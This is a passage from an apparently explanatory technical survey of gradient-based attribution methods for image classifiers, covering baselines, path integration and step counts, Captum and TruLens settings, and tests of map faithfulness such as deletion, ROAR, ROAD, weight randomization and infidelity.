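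The result resembles a Grad-CAM map, but its grid positions correspond less reliably to parts of the image. The receptive field of a convolutional unit limits which pixels can affect it. In a transformer, self-attention mixes information across all tokens, so after the first layer any token can depend on any patch. *SAP-ViT* (2026) warns that the position of an influential late token may not show which part of the image made it influential. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) suggests that transformers use irrelevant background patches to represent the image as a whole. A highlight on the sky could therefore come from information about the car.

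At the output of the last layer, only the class token is used to compute the class scores, so every patch token there has a gradient of exactly 0. Internal Influence would give all 196 patches a score of 0 and all the influence to the class token, which doesn't correspond to any part of the image. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, saw nearly blank maps for this reason when they weighted features by the patch tokens' gradients.

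Middle layers look like a better choice. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) trained linear models to read information from each of the 12 layers of ViT-B/16. Object boundaries were easiest to read at layers 5 and 6 and depth at layer 8, while both were much harder to read at layer 12. In the image encoders of two vision-language models, *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) could recover a token's position from early layers but could barely do so from the final ones. Wall and colleagues also found that intermediate layers often gave more plausible pictures than the last, though a plausible picture may still misrepresent what the network used.

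The two-step route can avoid the problem of token mixing by computing the influence of every pixel on an influential token, instead of assuming that the token depends on its own patch. But these pixel gradients are less reliable in a transformer than in a convolutional network. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) reports that the division into patches and the attention mechanism often add artificial structure to pixel maps. *LibraGrad* (2024) attributes the problem to several transformer components that disturb gradients as they pass back through the network.

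Vision transformers also have more possible settings. Wall and colleagues count well over 100 plausible Grad-CAM maps for a single ViT-B/16 model, depending on the layer, the position within that layer and the method of weighting features. For one photograph of a terrier, some maps highlighted the dog and others looked almost inverted. Of 175 papers that used Grad-CAM or a similar method on vision transformers, only 26 justified using it or cited an earlier adaptation that they followed. A transformer map labelled only "Grad-CAM" or "Internal Influence" is therefore not reproducible.

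*ConEx* (2026) concludes that the choice of layer matters more in transformers than in convolutional networks. On one of its quality measures, scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.54 for a transformer and from 0.63 to 0.68 for a convolutional network. But the paper tested the first, middle and last layers of the transformer and only the last three of the convolutional network, so we would expect a smaller range for the convolutional network even if both were equally sensitive to the choice of layer.

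### One image, noisy copies, a class or a path

Saturation can make the gradient at a single image 0. SmoothGrad instead averages the gradients of N noisy copies of the image:

SmoothGrad score of pixel i = (1/N) × [∂S/∂x_i at x + noise 1 + … + ∂S/∂x_i at x + noise N]

For the earlier score min(x₁ + x₂, 1), SmoothGrad helps when the sum is just above the cap. The image (0.6, 0.5) has a sum of 1.1, so its gradient is 0. If the noise in each pixel has a standard deviation of 0.1, the sum drops below the cap in about 24% of the copies, and SmoothGrad gives each pixel 0.24. The white image has a sum of 2, so practically no copy drops below the cap. A path from black to either image includes points below the cap, where the gradient is not 0.

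| Averaged over | Image (0.6, 0.5) | Image (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| The image alone | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy copies | 0.24 | 0 |
| Path from a black image | 0.91 | 0.5 |

Noise smooths out abrupt changes near the image but doesn't overcome deep saturation. Its practical benefit is a less speckled map. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on eight networks and 1,000 photographs. One test checks whether the highest-scoring pixel falls in a box around the object, which a random pixel does 61% of the time. Another measures the share of the total score that lies on the object itself, which is 18% for a random map.

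| | Plain gradient, ResNet-50 | SmoothGrad, ResNet-50 | Plain gradient, ViT-B/16 | SmoothGrad, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring pixel in the box | 82% | 97% | 65% | 85% |
| Share of the score on the object | 44% | 46% | 30% | 40% |

On ResNet-50, a convolutional network, SmoothGrad put the brightest pixel on the object much more often but hardly changed the object's share of the score. It seems mainly to have removed isolated bright pixels in the background. On the transformer, the plain gradient did little better than chance in the first test. The methods' rankings on different networks had an average correlation of only 0.35, so a setting that works on a convolutional network may not work on a transformer.

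SmoothGrad maps also changed much less than plain gradient maps when Nishankar and colleagues altered the images slightly. This partly follows from how SmoothGrad is defined, because averaging over small random changes reduces the effect of any one small change.

Captum can run any of its attribution methods on noisy copies of an image. Its *Algorithm Descriptions* explains that it can return the mean square or the variance (VarGrad) of the scores instead of their mean. If a pixel's gradient is +1 in half of the copies and −1 in the other half, the mean is 0, but the mean square and the variance are both 1. If the gradient is 3 in every copy, as for the left pixel in the score 3L + R, the variance is 0, so VarGrad can hide a pixel on which the output depends strongly and steadily.

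Averaging influence over a class suits hidden units better than pixels, but it can hide a unit that matters in only a few photographs. For example, a unit with an influence of 10 in 5 of 100 photographs and 0 in the rest has a mean of 0.5, so it ranks below a unit with an influence of 0.6 in all 100.

### The baseline

A path needs a starting point, and for Integrated Gradients this choice can decide whether a pixel gets any credit at all. Suppose a score rises as a pixel gets darker:

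S = max(1 − x, 0)

The pixel in the image is black, so x is 0 and the score is 1. With a black baseline, the pixel doesn't change along the path, so Integrated Gradients multiplies the average gradient of −1 by 0 and gives the pixel no credit. With a white baseline, the difference is 0 − 1 = −1, and the pixel gets (−1) × (−1) = 1. Completeness holds in both cases, because the score changes by 0 from the black baseline and by 1 from the white one.

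Internal Influence gives −1 with either baseline because it leaves out the multiplication, so it would show that the score is sensitive to the black pixel even from a black baseline. In other cases it still depends on the baseline. For the white image and the score min(x₁ + x₂, 1), each pixel's influence is 0.5 on a path from black. On a path from a grey image with both pixels at 0.5, each pixel's influence is 0, because the sum starts at 1 and the score never changes.

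Integrated Gradients gives no credit to pixels that match the baseline, whichever baseline is used. A white baseline gives no credit to white pixels, and a blurred copy of the photograph gives almost none to a clear sky, because blurring barely changes it.

If a network's images have the average colour subtracted, zero stands for that colour, not black. Nishankar and colleagues use the ImageNet preparation, which also divides by the standard deviation, so black is about −2.12 for red, −2.04 for green and −1.80 for blue. With Captum's default baseline of zero, the path for such a network starts from grey.

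Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee published an influential analysis of common baselines in 2020. One of their objections to the zero baseline, as Sarpong and Commey recount, was that black pixels can themselves be features. The average image is also imperfect, because for ImageNet it is a uniform grey that no real photograph resembles. *FRInGe* (2026) credits Sturmfels and colleagues with arguing that each baseline reflects a different idea of what a missing feature is, which is a reason to use several.

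Expected Gradients, a method by Erion and colleagues, averages Integrated Gradients over baselines drawn from the data. In the dark-pixel example, if the pixel is black in half of the baselines and white in the other half, it gets a credit of 0.5. Averaging avoids the worst case but mixes answers to different questions. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) objects to weighting all baselines equally, because a baseline that works for one image may fail for another. It proposes weights that depend on the image.

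*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compared three baselines on 500 ImageNet photographs with a small convolutional network. On its measure of quality, where higher is better, Integrated Gradients scored 0.156 with zeros, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy. Of the other two methods tested, one did best with the average colour, and the paper's own method did best with zeros. The best baseline therefore depends on the path as well as the network.

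The choice of baseline can also change what the scores describe. For microscope slides of tissue, *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) found that a baseline of zeros could carry an unintended meaning for the network, and that the dataset average tended to favour the more common class. It instead uses patches without tumours as the baseline when explaining slides with tumours. The scores then describe what separates the two classes, which is useful to a pathologist but would be misleading as an account of everything the network used.

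### The path

Internal Influence leaves out the multiplication, which removes one way a baseline can distort the result. The baseline can still distort it through the gradients, which come from every image on the path, including some that don't look like real photographs.

The 2018 axioms were meant to avoid images outside the data, but they can't when the user chooses a path as the distribution. In Sarpong and Commey's two-feature example, a straight path from zero starts well outside the data, while a path from a blurred input stays inside it.

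*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) averages attributions over baselines taken from the path itself. If these baselines are spread evenly from the original baseline to the photograph, the gradient at a fraction α of the way gets a weight proportional to α, because only paths from baselines before that point pass through it. Images close to the photograph therefore count more than dark ones, but saturation returns to some extent. For the white image in the capped example, the half of the path where the score changes gets 25% of the weight, compared with 50% in the ordinary average.

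*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) uses a path through distributions of images. The path starts from random noise in every pixel and narrows towards the photograph, and the method follows the network's average output along it. This removes the dependence on a single starting image. However, each pixel's noise is independent, whereas neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar, so the network still receives images it is unlikely to have seen in training.

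Captum also offers Layer Integrated Gradients, which follows a straight line between a layer's values for the baseline and for the image, whereas its Internal Influence follows a straight line between the baseline and the image themselves. If a unit rises from 0 to 1 halfway along the image path and then falls back to 0, Internal Influence includes gradients at all of these values, while Layer Integrated Gradients keeps the unit at 0 throughout. The line inside the layer can also pass through combinations of unit values that no image would produce.

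### The number of steps

A program samples only some of the images on a path, so its average has an error that depends on how quickly the gradient changes between them. For the image (0.9, 0.6) in the capped example, the exact influence is 0.667. The table shows the influence computed by dividing the path into equal steps and sampling the midpoint of each, along with the sum of the Integrated Gradients attributions, which should be 1.

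| Steps | Influence of each pixel | Sum of attributions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Exact | 0.667 | 1 |

*The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) calls for "sufficiently small intervals", but how small they must be depends on the network. In the GoogLeNet experiment described earlier, the probability of the top class levelled off at about a fifth of full brightness for most photographs. Only two of 10 evenly spaced images would fall in that first fifth, compared with 10 of 50. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* nevertheless used 10 steps to score hidden units for 50,000 photographs, which took a fifth of the computation that 50 steps would have needed. Ten steps may be accurate enough for patterns across a dataset, where some errors average out, but they are riskier for a single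 map.

By default, Captum uses Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which places the images unevenly and gives them unequal weights. This is usually much more accurate than equal steps for a smooth curve, but the advantage may be small for a ReLU network because its gradients change abruptly.

Integrated Gradients and conductance satisfy completeness, so a large gap between the sum of their scores and the change in output means that the program needs more steps. Captum's *Layer Attribution* describes an option that returns this gap for conductance. Captum's Internal Influence function has no such option, because influences do not add up to a known total. A user can double the number of steps and see whether the scores and their order change. The user can also run conductance with the same layer, baseline and number of steps. Because conductance depends on the same gradients, a large gap there warns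 that Internal Influence may need more steps too.

A small gap doesn't guarantee accurate scores. If one pixel's score is 0.1 too high and another's is 0.1 too low, the total is still correct. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a family of methods for which the check is meaningless. These methods divide the change in output at each step among the pixels, using weights that add up to 1, so the total is always right, even with a single step, whether or not the division is accurate.

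### InternalInfluence in Captum and TruLens

Captum and TruLens each have a function named InternalInfluence, but the two functions have different settings. For the white image in the capped example, Captum's function gives the unit y = x₁ + x₂ a score of 0.5 on its default path, if zero means black. With the same path, TruLens by default multiplies this average by the unit's activation of 2 and gives 1. If the user chooses only the white image as the distribution, TruLens gives 0. (Why multiplying matters so much was clear from the ablation tests.)

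Captum's function can reproduce more of the 2018 definition with some extra work. If the user passes the image itself as the baseline, every point on the path is that image and the result is the plain gradient. Averaging these results over a set of photographs gives the influence for a class. To explain the difference between two classes, the user has to write a modified output function for the network, whereas TruLens accepts a pair of class numbers.

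Neither library's reference page gives the function's maintenance status. Captum's website has a 2026 copyright notice, but this is weak evidence that anyone still maintains the function. Anyone starting a new project should check each library's latest release date and whether it works with their version of PyTorch or another framework.

| Setting | Captum | TruLens |
|---|---|---|
| Parts scored | Units in the output of a chosen layer, or in its input | Units at any chosen cut in the network |
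| Output explained | One output of the network, such as a class score | Any chosen quantity, including a comparison of two classes |
| Averaged over | Straight path from a baseline to the image; the default baseline is zero | Any distribution the user chooses |
| Number of images | 50 by default | Depends on the distribution; 50 by default for its Integrated Gradients |
| Multiplied by activation | No | Yes, unless the user turns it off |

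## How can one test whether the highlighted pixels drove the decision?

A classifier can rely on the background, so a good test has to involve the classifier and not just check whether the highlight map falls on the object, as people often do. Researchers have deleted the highlighted pixels, scrambled the classifier's weights, and trained classifiers for which the pixels that matter are known in advance. These tests have all exposed weak highlighting methods, but they all have faults too.

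### Deleting and inserting pixels

The deletion test applies to pixels the idea behind switching off hidden units. A program sorts the pixels by score, blackens the highest-scoring ones, runs the classifier again, and continues until no pixels are left. A good ranking makes the output fall quickly, so its average output along the way is low:

deletion score = [output with 0 pixels deleted + output with 1 deleted + … + output with all n deleted] / (n + 1)

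The insertion test starts from a black image and adds pixels in the same order. A good ranking makes the output rise quickly, so a higher average is better.

In *Interpreting Interpretations*, Wang, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) connect the two tests with the logical concepts of necessity and sufficiency. A pixel is necessary if the output falls without it, and sufficient if it can produce the output by itself. In their example, an image has three pixels, all with the value 1, and the score is max(x₁, x₂). Blackening either x₁ or x₂ alone leaves the score at 1 because the other pixel still has that value, so neither is necessary. Each is sufficient, and x₃ is irrelevant.

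| Ranking, highest first | Output during deletion | Deletion score | Output during insertion | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₃, x₂, x₁ | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.75 |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.75 |

The deletion test gives the first two rankings the same score, even though the first puts the irrelevant pixel at the top. The insertion test gives these two different scores but gives the last two the same score.

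The distinction between necessary and sufficient pixels also matters in practice. Suppose a network that recognises stop signs has learned to use the pole. It will miss signs without a pole if the pole is necessary, and report signs where there are only poles if the pole is sufficient. Wang and colleagues consider missing a sign more dangerous, so they would look for that error with a method that does well on deletion.

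In a comparison on 9,600 ImageNet photographs with VGG16, DeepLIFT did relatively well on deletion and Grad-CAM on insertion, but no method was clearly best on both. Grad-CAM may do well on insertion because it highlights connected regions, so the first pixels inserted already form a recognisable piece of the object.

Both tests use only the order of the scores. If the classifier's output is 2x₁ + x₂ and both pixels are 1, pixel scores of 2 and 1 do exactly as well as scores of 100 and 1. Wang and colleagues therefore add a test of proportionality, in which two groups of pixels with the same total score should have the same effect on the output. For example, if four pixels score 3, 1, 1 and 1, deleting the first should change the output as much as deleting the other three together. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad did slightly better than the other methods when this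 test deleted pixels, but not when it inserted them.

Wang and colleagues multiplied the gradients by the pixel values, so they compared all three of these methods as attributions. They left testing influence-directed explanations for future work, although Datta and Fredrikson co-authored both papers.

### Retraining on the edited images

A photograph with thousands of black dots looks unlike anything the classifier was trained on. The classifier's output may therefore fall because the image is strange, not because the missing pixels were important.

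Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their ResNet-50 network classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly, but its accuracy fell to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. A new network trained on such images reached 63.53%, which shows that most of the information about the class was still there and the original network had been unable to use it.

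Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), builds on this result. They used a method to score the pixels in every training and test image, then replaced the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour. They trained a new network from scratch on the edited training images and measured its accuracy on the edited test images. The lower the accuracy, the more useful information the method had found. They also ran the reverse test, keeping the highest-scoring pixels and replacing the rest. In total, they trained five networks on each of 540 edited datasets.

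The table shows percentage accuracy on Birdsnap, a collection of bird photographs. The network reached 66.65% on intact images. In both columns, 10% of the pixels remain.

| Ranking | Top 90% removed (lower is better) | Only top 10% kept (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.12 | 37.24 |
| Edge filter | 44.33 | 44.81 |
| Gradient | 56.08 | 57.51 |
| Integrated Gradients | 60.30 | 62.64 |
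| SmoothGrad | 65.02 | 64.64 |
| SmoothGrad with squared gradients | 12.40 | 55.32 |
| VarGrad | 9.23 | 55.03 |

In the removal test, the gradient and Integrated Gradients did worse than random deletion at every percentage of pixels removed, on ImageNet, Birdsnap and a set of food photographs. They also did no better than an edge filter, which doesn't use the network. Only the methods that average squared gradients over noisy copies of the image, or measure the variance of the gradients across those copies, clearly beat random deletion.

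Gradients did badly in this test partly because of how it treated negative scores. Hooker and colleagues ranked the pixels by signed score, so the 10% that survived the removal were those with the lowest scores, including the most strongly negative ones. These pixels may be as useful to a network for identifying the class as the most positive ones, which would explain why the two figures for the gradient are so similar. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores before ranking them, the basic methods did only slightly better than random. This squared result is the relevant one for the plain gradient map, which uses absolute values.

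A more basic objection to ROAR is that it measures a different network from the one the map explains. Suppose a car can be recognised from its wheels or its roof, and the original network uses only the roof. A perfect map will highlight the roof. But a new network trained without the roof can learn to use the wheels, so accuracy stays high and the perfect map scores badly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of network and the redundant information. They argue that testing with several percentages of pixels removed would reveal redundancy, because accuracy drops sharply once the last copy of the information is gone.

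One argument for retraining the model after removing features uses an artificial dataset of 16 features, only four of which contain information about the label. The 12 uninformative features were deliberately ranked first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as these features were removed, which made the bad ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until all 12, or 75% of the features, were gone.

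In this example, all 16 features contained noise from a shared source, and a linear model can use an uninformative feature to subtract that noise from an informative one. The original model therefore probably did rely on some of the 12 uninformative features, and the quick fall in accuracy would have correctly reflected that reliance. ROAR shows where the data contain information about the class, not which features a particular network used.

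### The shape of the deleted area

Deleting pixels can also add information. For example, if a classifier decides whether an object is on the left or right of an image, a good map highlights the object, and deleting the highlighted pixels leaves a hole where the object was. A retrained network can use the hole's position to classify the image. Its accuracy remains high, so the good map fails the test.

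Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) showed in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* that this happens with real photographs. They trained a network on only the masks, which record whether each pixel was deleted or kept, for images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With masks from Integrated Gradients averaged over noisy copies of each image, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full images. The leak may also explain the SmoothGrad row in the Birdsnap table, where accuracy stayed close to that for intact images whether the highest-scoring pixels were removed or kept.

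Their remedy, ROAD (Remove and Debias), makes the holes hard to see. It replaces each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours and adds a little noise:

new value = (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) / 6 + (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours) / 12 + noise

If the direct neighbours all have a brightness of 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the new pixel gets 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 before the program adds noise. When some neighbours are missing too, the program solves the equations for all the missing pixels together.

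To test the remedy, Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods twice, once by deleting the highest-scoring pixels first and once by deleting the lowest-scoring first. A method that orders pixels well should do well both times. With a fixed fill colour and retraining, the two rankings were unrelated (correlation −0.01). With the new filling, the correlation rose to 0.61. Integrated Gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image had been the worst of four closely related methods in one deletion order and the best in the other. With the new filling, it was the best in both.

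Retraining also became almost unnecessary, because the methods ranked similarly with and without it. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.84 when the highest-scoring pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the lowest-scoring pixels were removed first. ROAD therefore skips retraining and took 33 seconds to test one method, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR.

The gain in speed is clear, but agreement between two versions of a test does not prove that either is right, because both can share a bias. Filling in deleted pixels from their neighbours favours some arrangements of pixels over others. When a map's highest-scoring pixels are scattered over the image, the surviving neighbours restore most of what was deleted, but when they form a compact patch, the middle of the patch has no surviving neighbours and its detail is lost. Two maps could therefore identify equally important pixels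 and get different test scores.

### Blurring a map improves its score

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, tested the effect of compact patches. On photographs of 200 bird species, they compared two ways of deleting pixels at random, neither of which uses the network. One deleted single pixels and the other a single rectangle of the same total area. These are the accuracies after retraining:

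| Share deleted | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 76% | 73% | 71% | 68% | 62% |
| Random rectangle | 66% | 44% | 28% | 17% | 5% |

A random rectangle scores very well as an explanation under ROAR. This also casts doubt on squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad, the two methods that did best in the test by Hooker and colleagues, who noticed that these two tended to remove whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels. Some of their advantage may come from the shape of the deleted area rather than from better identifying the pixels the network uses.

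In a 2026 workshop version of their paper, Song and colleagues took existing maps and either applied a Gaussian blur or replaced each score with the largest one nearby. Neither operation uses the network, so by the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, neither can add information about it. Yet the blur improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the average ROAD result in 78 of 81. The other operation improved them in 74 and 76 comparisons, respectively. The comparisons covered three datasets, nine kinds of map and three percentages of deleted pixels. Many of the differences were small, and the results for Grad-CAM, whose maps are already smooth, were inconclusive.

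They also prove that a map with no information about the network can score higher than one that has it. Suppose an image has two independent pixels, each 0 or 1, and the label is the value of the first. One map highlights whichever pixel the network relies on, which is the second in half of the cases. Deleting the second pixel leaves the label readable from the first, so this map gets a mediocre score. A map that always highlights the first pixel, regardless of the network, scores higher because deleting that pixel removes the label every time.

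Blurring does not necessarily make a map worse. Gradients are noisy, so averaging over neighbouring pixels can show more accurately which region matters, even though it adds no new information. But a better ROAR or ROAD score could come from this averaging or merely from a shape that suits the test, and the score alone is not enough to distinguish the two. Since TruLens blurs its maps by default, anyone who compares methods should apply the same blur to all of them.

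### Scrambling the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) kept the images the same and changed the network. They computed maps for an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet, then replaced the weights of its top block with random numbers and computed the maps again. They continued downwards through 17 blocks until nothing the network had learned was left. A map that stays the same throughout cannot depend on what the network learned, so it would be useless for finding errors in the network.

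The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, so these methods passed. The maps from guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM stayed almost the same. They also resemble the output of an edge detector, which uses no network.

The result for Integrated Gradients depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. After they scrambled several blocks, the outline of a bird was still visible and the absolute scores stayed correlated with the original ones. But when they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they scrambled the top layers. The outline survives because Integrated Gradients multiplies by the pixel's difference from the baseline. For a linear model with random weights and a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives a noisy copy of the photograph. The path version of Internal Influence leaves out this factor and would give only the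 random weights.

The gradients of an untrained network can still trace the edges in an image. Adebayo and colleagues show this with a network that has one convolutional filter, a ReLU at every position and a final sum. The gradient for a pixel depends on which of the ReLUs around it are on. In a patch of uniform colour, the ReLUs are all on or all off, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge, some are on and others are off, so the edge stands out even if the filter is random.

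In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images. A large network can memorise such labels, and theirs reached more than 95% accuracy on the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. If a map stays the same after this, it cannot explain how the images relate to their labels. Gradient maps changed substantially. For handwritten digits, guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so someone who saw only the map could have taken it for a sensible explanation. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) supports the general pattern, since the methods that leave the backpropagated gradients unmodified all responded to random weights.

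### Objections to the scrambling test

Passing the test is not much of an achievement, because noise passes it too. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, make this point about structural similarity, one of the measures that Adebayo and colleagues used to compare maps. For two maps A and B, it contains the factor

[2 × covariance of A and B + C] / [variance of A + variance of B + C]

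where C is a small constant. If the maps are independent noise, their covariance is about zero. With variances of 1 and a C of 0.01, the factor is about 0.005, so the maps count as almost completely different, which is the best possible result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, and some of their success in this test may come from that.

Binder and colleagues also argue that scrambling the top layers should not completely change a faithful map. The lower layers stay the same, and if they do not respond to a pixel, the layers above them cannot either. They scrambled VGG16 from layer 12 upwards and found that a lake surface and a patch of grass had little relevance both before and after. In ResNet-34, which has connections that skip layers, scrambling a single layer left even the class scores correlated with the original ones, so a map that changed completely would have misrepresented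 the network.

Finally, the scrambling test's results conflict with those of tests that edit the image. Binder and colleagues covered parts of photographs with patches from a blurred copy and found that guided backpropagation, which fails the scrambling test, did substantially better than the gradient and Integrated Gradients. Blurred patches favour maps with compact regions, so this result may be another case of the bias that Song and colleagues describe.

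These objections are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change. They are a weaker defense of a method whose maps stay the same even after every layer is randomized, because no intact lower layers remain to explain the similarity.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) offers a better defence of guided backpropagation. If a photograph contains one object on a plain background, almost any method will highlight the object, whatever the network's weights are. The paper therefore uses images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trains one network to name the digit and another the shape. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both pass this version of the test, because their maps highlight the object that determines the label and look different from those of a random network. So the 2018 failure was partly due to the task. It is still a reason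 for caution with photographs that have a single dominant object, which are common in ImageNet.

For the two-step version of Internal Influence, a test that scrambles the top layers has to compare the rankings of hidden units as well as the pixel maps. The second step computes how each pixel affects one hidden unit, which depends only on the layers below that unit. Scrambling only the layers above therefore leaves that unit's map unchanged, which is the correct result. The ranking of units in the first step should change, so a test that compared only the maps for a fixed unit would wrongly fail the method.

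### Networks with known answers

In all the tests so far, no one knows which pixels the network used. Several researchers have avoided this problem by building the data so that the network must rely mostly on known pixels.

*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) describes a test that uses ordinary images. One first reassigns the labels so that an image's original content no longer predicts its label well, then adds a feature that does, such as a watermark in one corner. A network trained on these images can be highly accurate only if it uses the watermark. With two classes and randomly assigned labels, for example, a network that ignored the watermark would be right about 50% of the time, so an accuracy of 95% shows that the network uses the watermark. If the watermark covers 5% of the image, a random attribution map will put about 5% of its total score there,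 and a good map should put far more.

The guarantee covers a region, not individual pixels. The network might detect the watermark from a single corner, in which case a map that highlights only that corner would be correct. It is also unclear what a map should highlight in an image without a watermark, where the network's evidence is the watermark's absence.

*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) requires less knowledge of the right answer. Its benchmark includes pairs of networks where a feature is known to matter more to one than to the other, so a method only has to get that comparison right. Some widely used methods were more likely than others to produce false positives, attributing importance to features that were unimportant.

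*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) provides the most relevant case for Internal Influence. It tests plain gradients on BlockMNIST, a dataset in which each image contains two blocks, one above the other, and either can be the informative one. When the informative block was at the bottom, the gradients of ordinarily trained networks also highlighted the top block, because other images in the dataset have the informative block there. The paper calls this feature leakage and proves that it occurs in a simplified version of the dataset, for very wide networks with one hidden layer.

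A linear score shows how leakage can arise. Suppose the score is T + B, where T and B are the amounts of evidence in the top and bottom blocks. An image with T = 0 and B = 1 scores 1, all of it from the bottom block. But the gradient is 1 for both blocks, because adding evidence to either would raise the score equally. The map is therefore wrong about which block produced this score, though it correctly shows that the score is sensitive to both. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero would credit only the bottom block. The experiment is thus strong evidence against reading gradients as credit, but not against reading them as sensitivities. Averaging the pixel gradients over a whole class would not help, since the class contains both images with evidence at the top and images with evidence at the bottom.

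*AttributionLab* (2023) goes further by making both the images and the network synthetic, so the right answer is known. It acknowledges that these settings may look primitive compared with real photographs and networks. A method that passes such a test may still fail on a large classifier, but if it fails the test, there should be a good explanation for the failure before anyone uses it where the answer is unknown.

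### Infidelity

Rong and colleagues mention another measure based on changes to the input, the infidelity score that Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019. Captum includes a function for it. The idea is to treat the scores as a prediction of what will happen when the image changes, and then measure the error:

infidelity = average of { [I₁ × score of pixel 1 + I₂ × score of pixel 2 + …] − [f(x) − f(x − I)] }²

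Here I is the list of amounts subtracted from the pixels, and f is the output. The program draws I at random from a distribution the user chooses. The first bracket is the predicted fall in the output, and the second is the actual fall. Lower values are better, and 0 is perfect.

For the earlier score min(x₁ + x₂, 1), much depends on the changes. For the white image, the gradient is 0 for both pixels, while the path version of Internal Influence assigns each pixel 0.5.

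| Change to the white image | Actual fall | Squared error, gradient | Squared error, path version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pixels turn black | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the left pixel turns black | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Both pixels darken by 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

If the program blackens both pixels half of the time and only the left one the other half, the infidelity is 0.5 for the gradient and 0.125 for the path version. If it only darkens the image slightly, the gradient has a perfect score. These results are consistent because the first case tests predictions for large changes and the second for small ones. An infidelity score therefore can't be interpreted without a description of the changes.

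Unlike deletion tests, infidelity also depends on the size of the scores. If we double every score, the map looks the same after scaling, but the predicted changes in the classifier's output double. Captum has an option that rescales the scores before it computes the error.

Attributions need a different adjustment. For the score 2 + 3L + R and an image with L = 0.1, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives the left pixel 0.3. Blackening this pixel lowers the score by 0.3, but the formula would predict a drop of 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, because the attribution already includes the factor of 0.1. A correct attribution therefore looks bad unless the program first divides the change by the pixel's difference from the baseline. Captum provides a helper function for this.

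Large changes also bring back the problem of strange images, since infidelity does not involve retraining. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* suggests that random weights can also raise the score by making the network's output less smooth, so that a single gradient predicts nearby outputs less accurately.

### What the tests cover for Internal Influence

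Hooker et al. and Adebayo et al. tested two special cases of Internal Influence for pixels, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, though they did not test Internal Influence by name. They also tested Integrated Gradients, but those results do not carry over to the path version of Internal Influence, because Integrated Gradients includes an extra multiplication that affects both the ranking of the pixels and the look of the map. The pixel tests also do not cover averages over a class of photographs or influences on hidden units, for which the closest evidence is still the ablation of units. The deletion test puts influence at the same disadvantage as switching off filters did, because blackening a bright pixel is a larger change than blackening a dark one.

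To test the path version on a particular classifier, a user can start by scrambling the weights, which takes little compute and can rule out a map that does not depend on the network. For a deletion test, the Birdsnap results suggest ranking the pixels both by signed score and by absolute score. The comparison should include a random ranking, an edge filter and a random rectangle, because unless the map beats all three, the test has not shown that it depends on the network. The test is also worth repeating for each new classifier, since Nishankar and colleagues found that methods rank very differently on different networks.

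## Can the highlights change while the classifier's answer stays the same?

The highlights can change even when every probability stays the same. This can happen if someone adds the same function to all the class scores, if a preprocessing step changes what a pixel value of zero means, or if the photograph changes too slightly for a person to notice.

### Adding the same function to every class score

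In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret take any function g of the image and add it to every class score. The softmax then gives

exp(S_c + g) / [exp(S_1 + g) + … + exp(S_n + g)] = exp(S_c) / [exp(S_1) + … + exp(S_n)]

because exp(g) is a factor of every term and cancels. The gradient of the class score does change:

∂(S_c + g)/∂x_i = ∂S_c/∂x_i + ∂g/∂x_i

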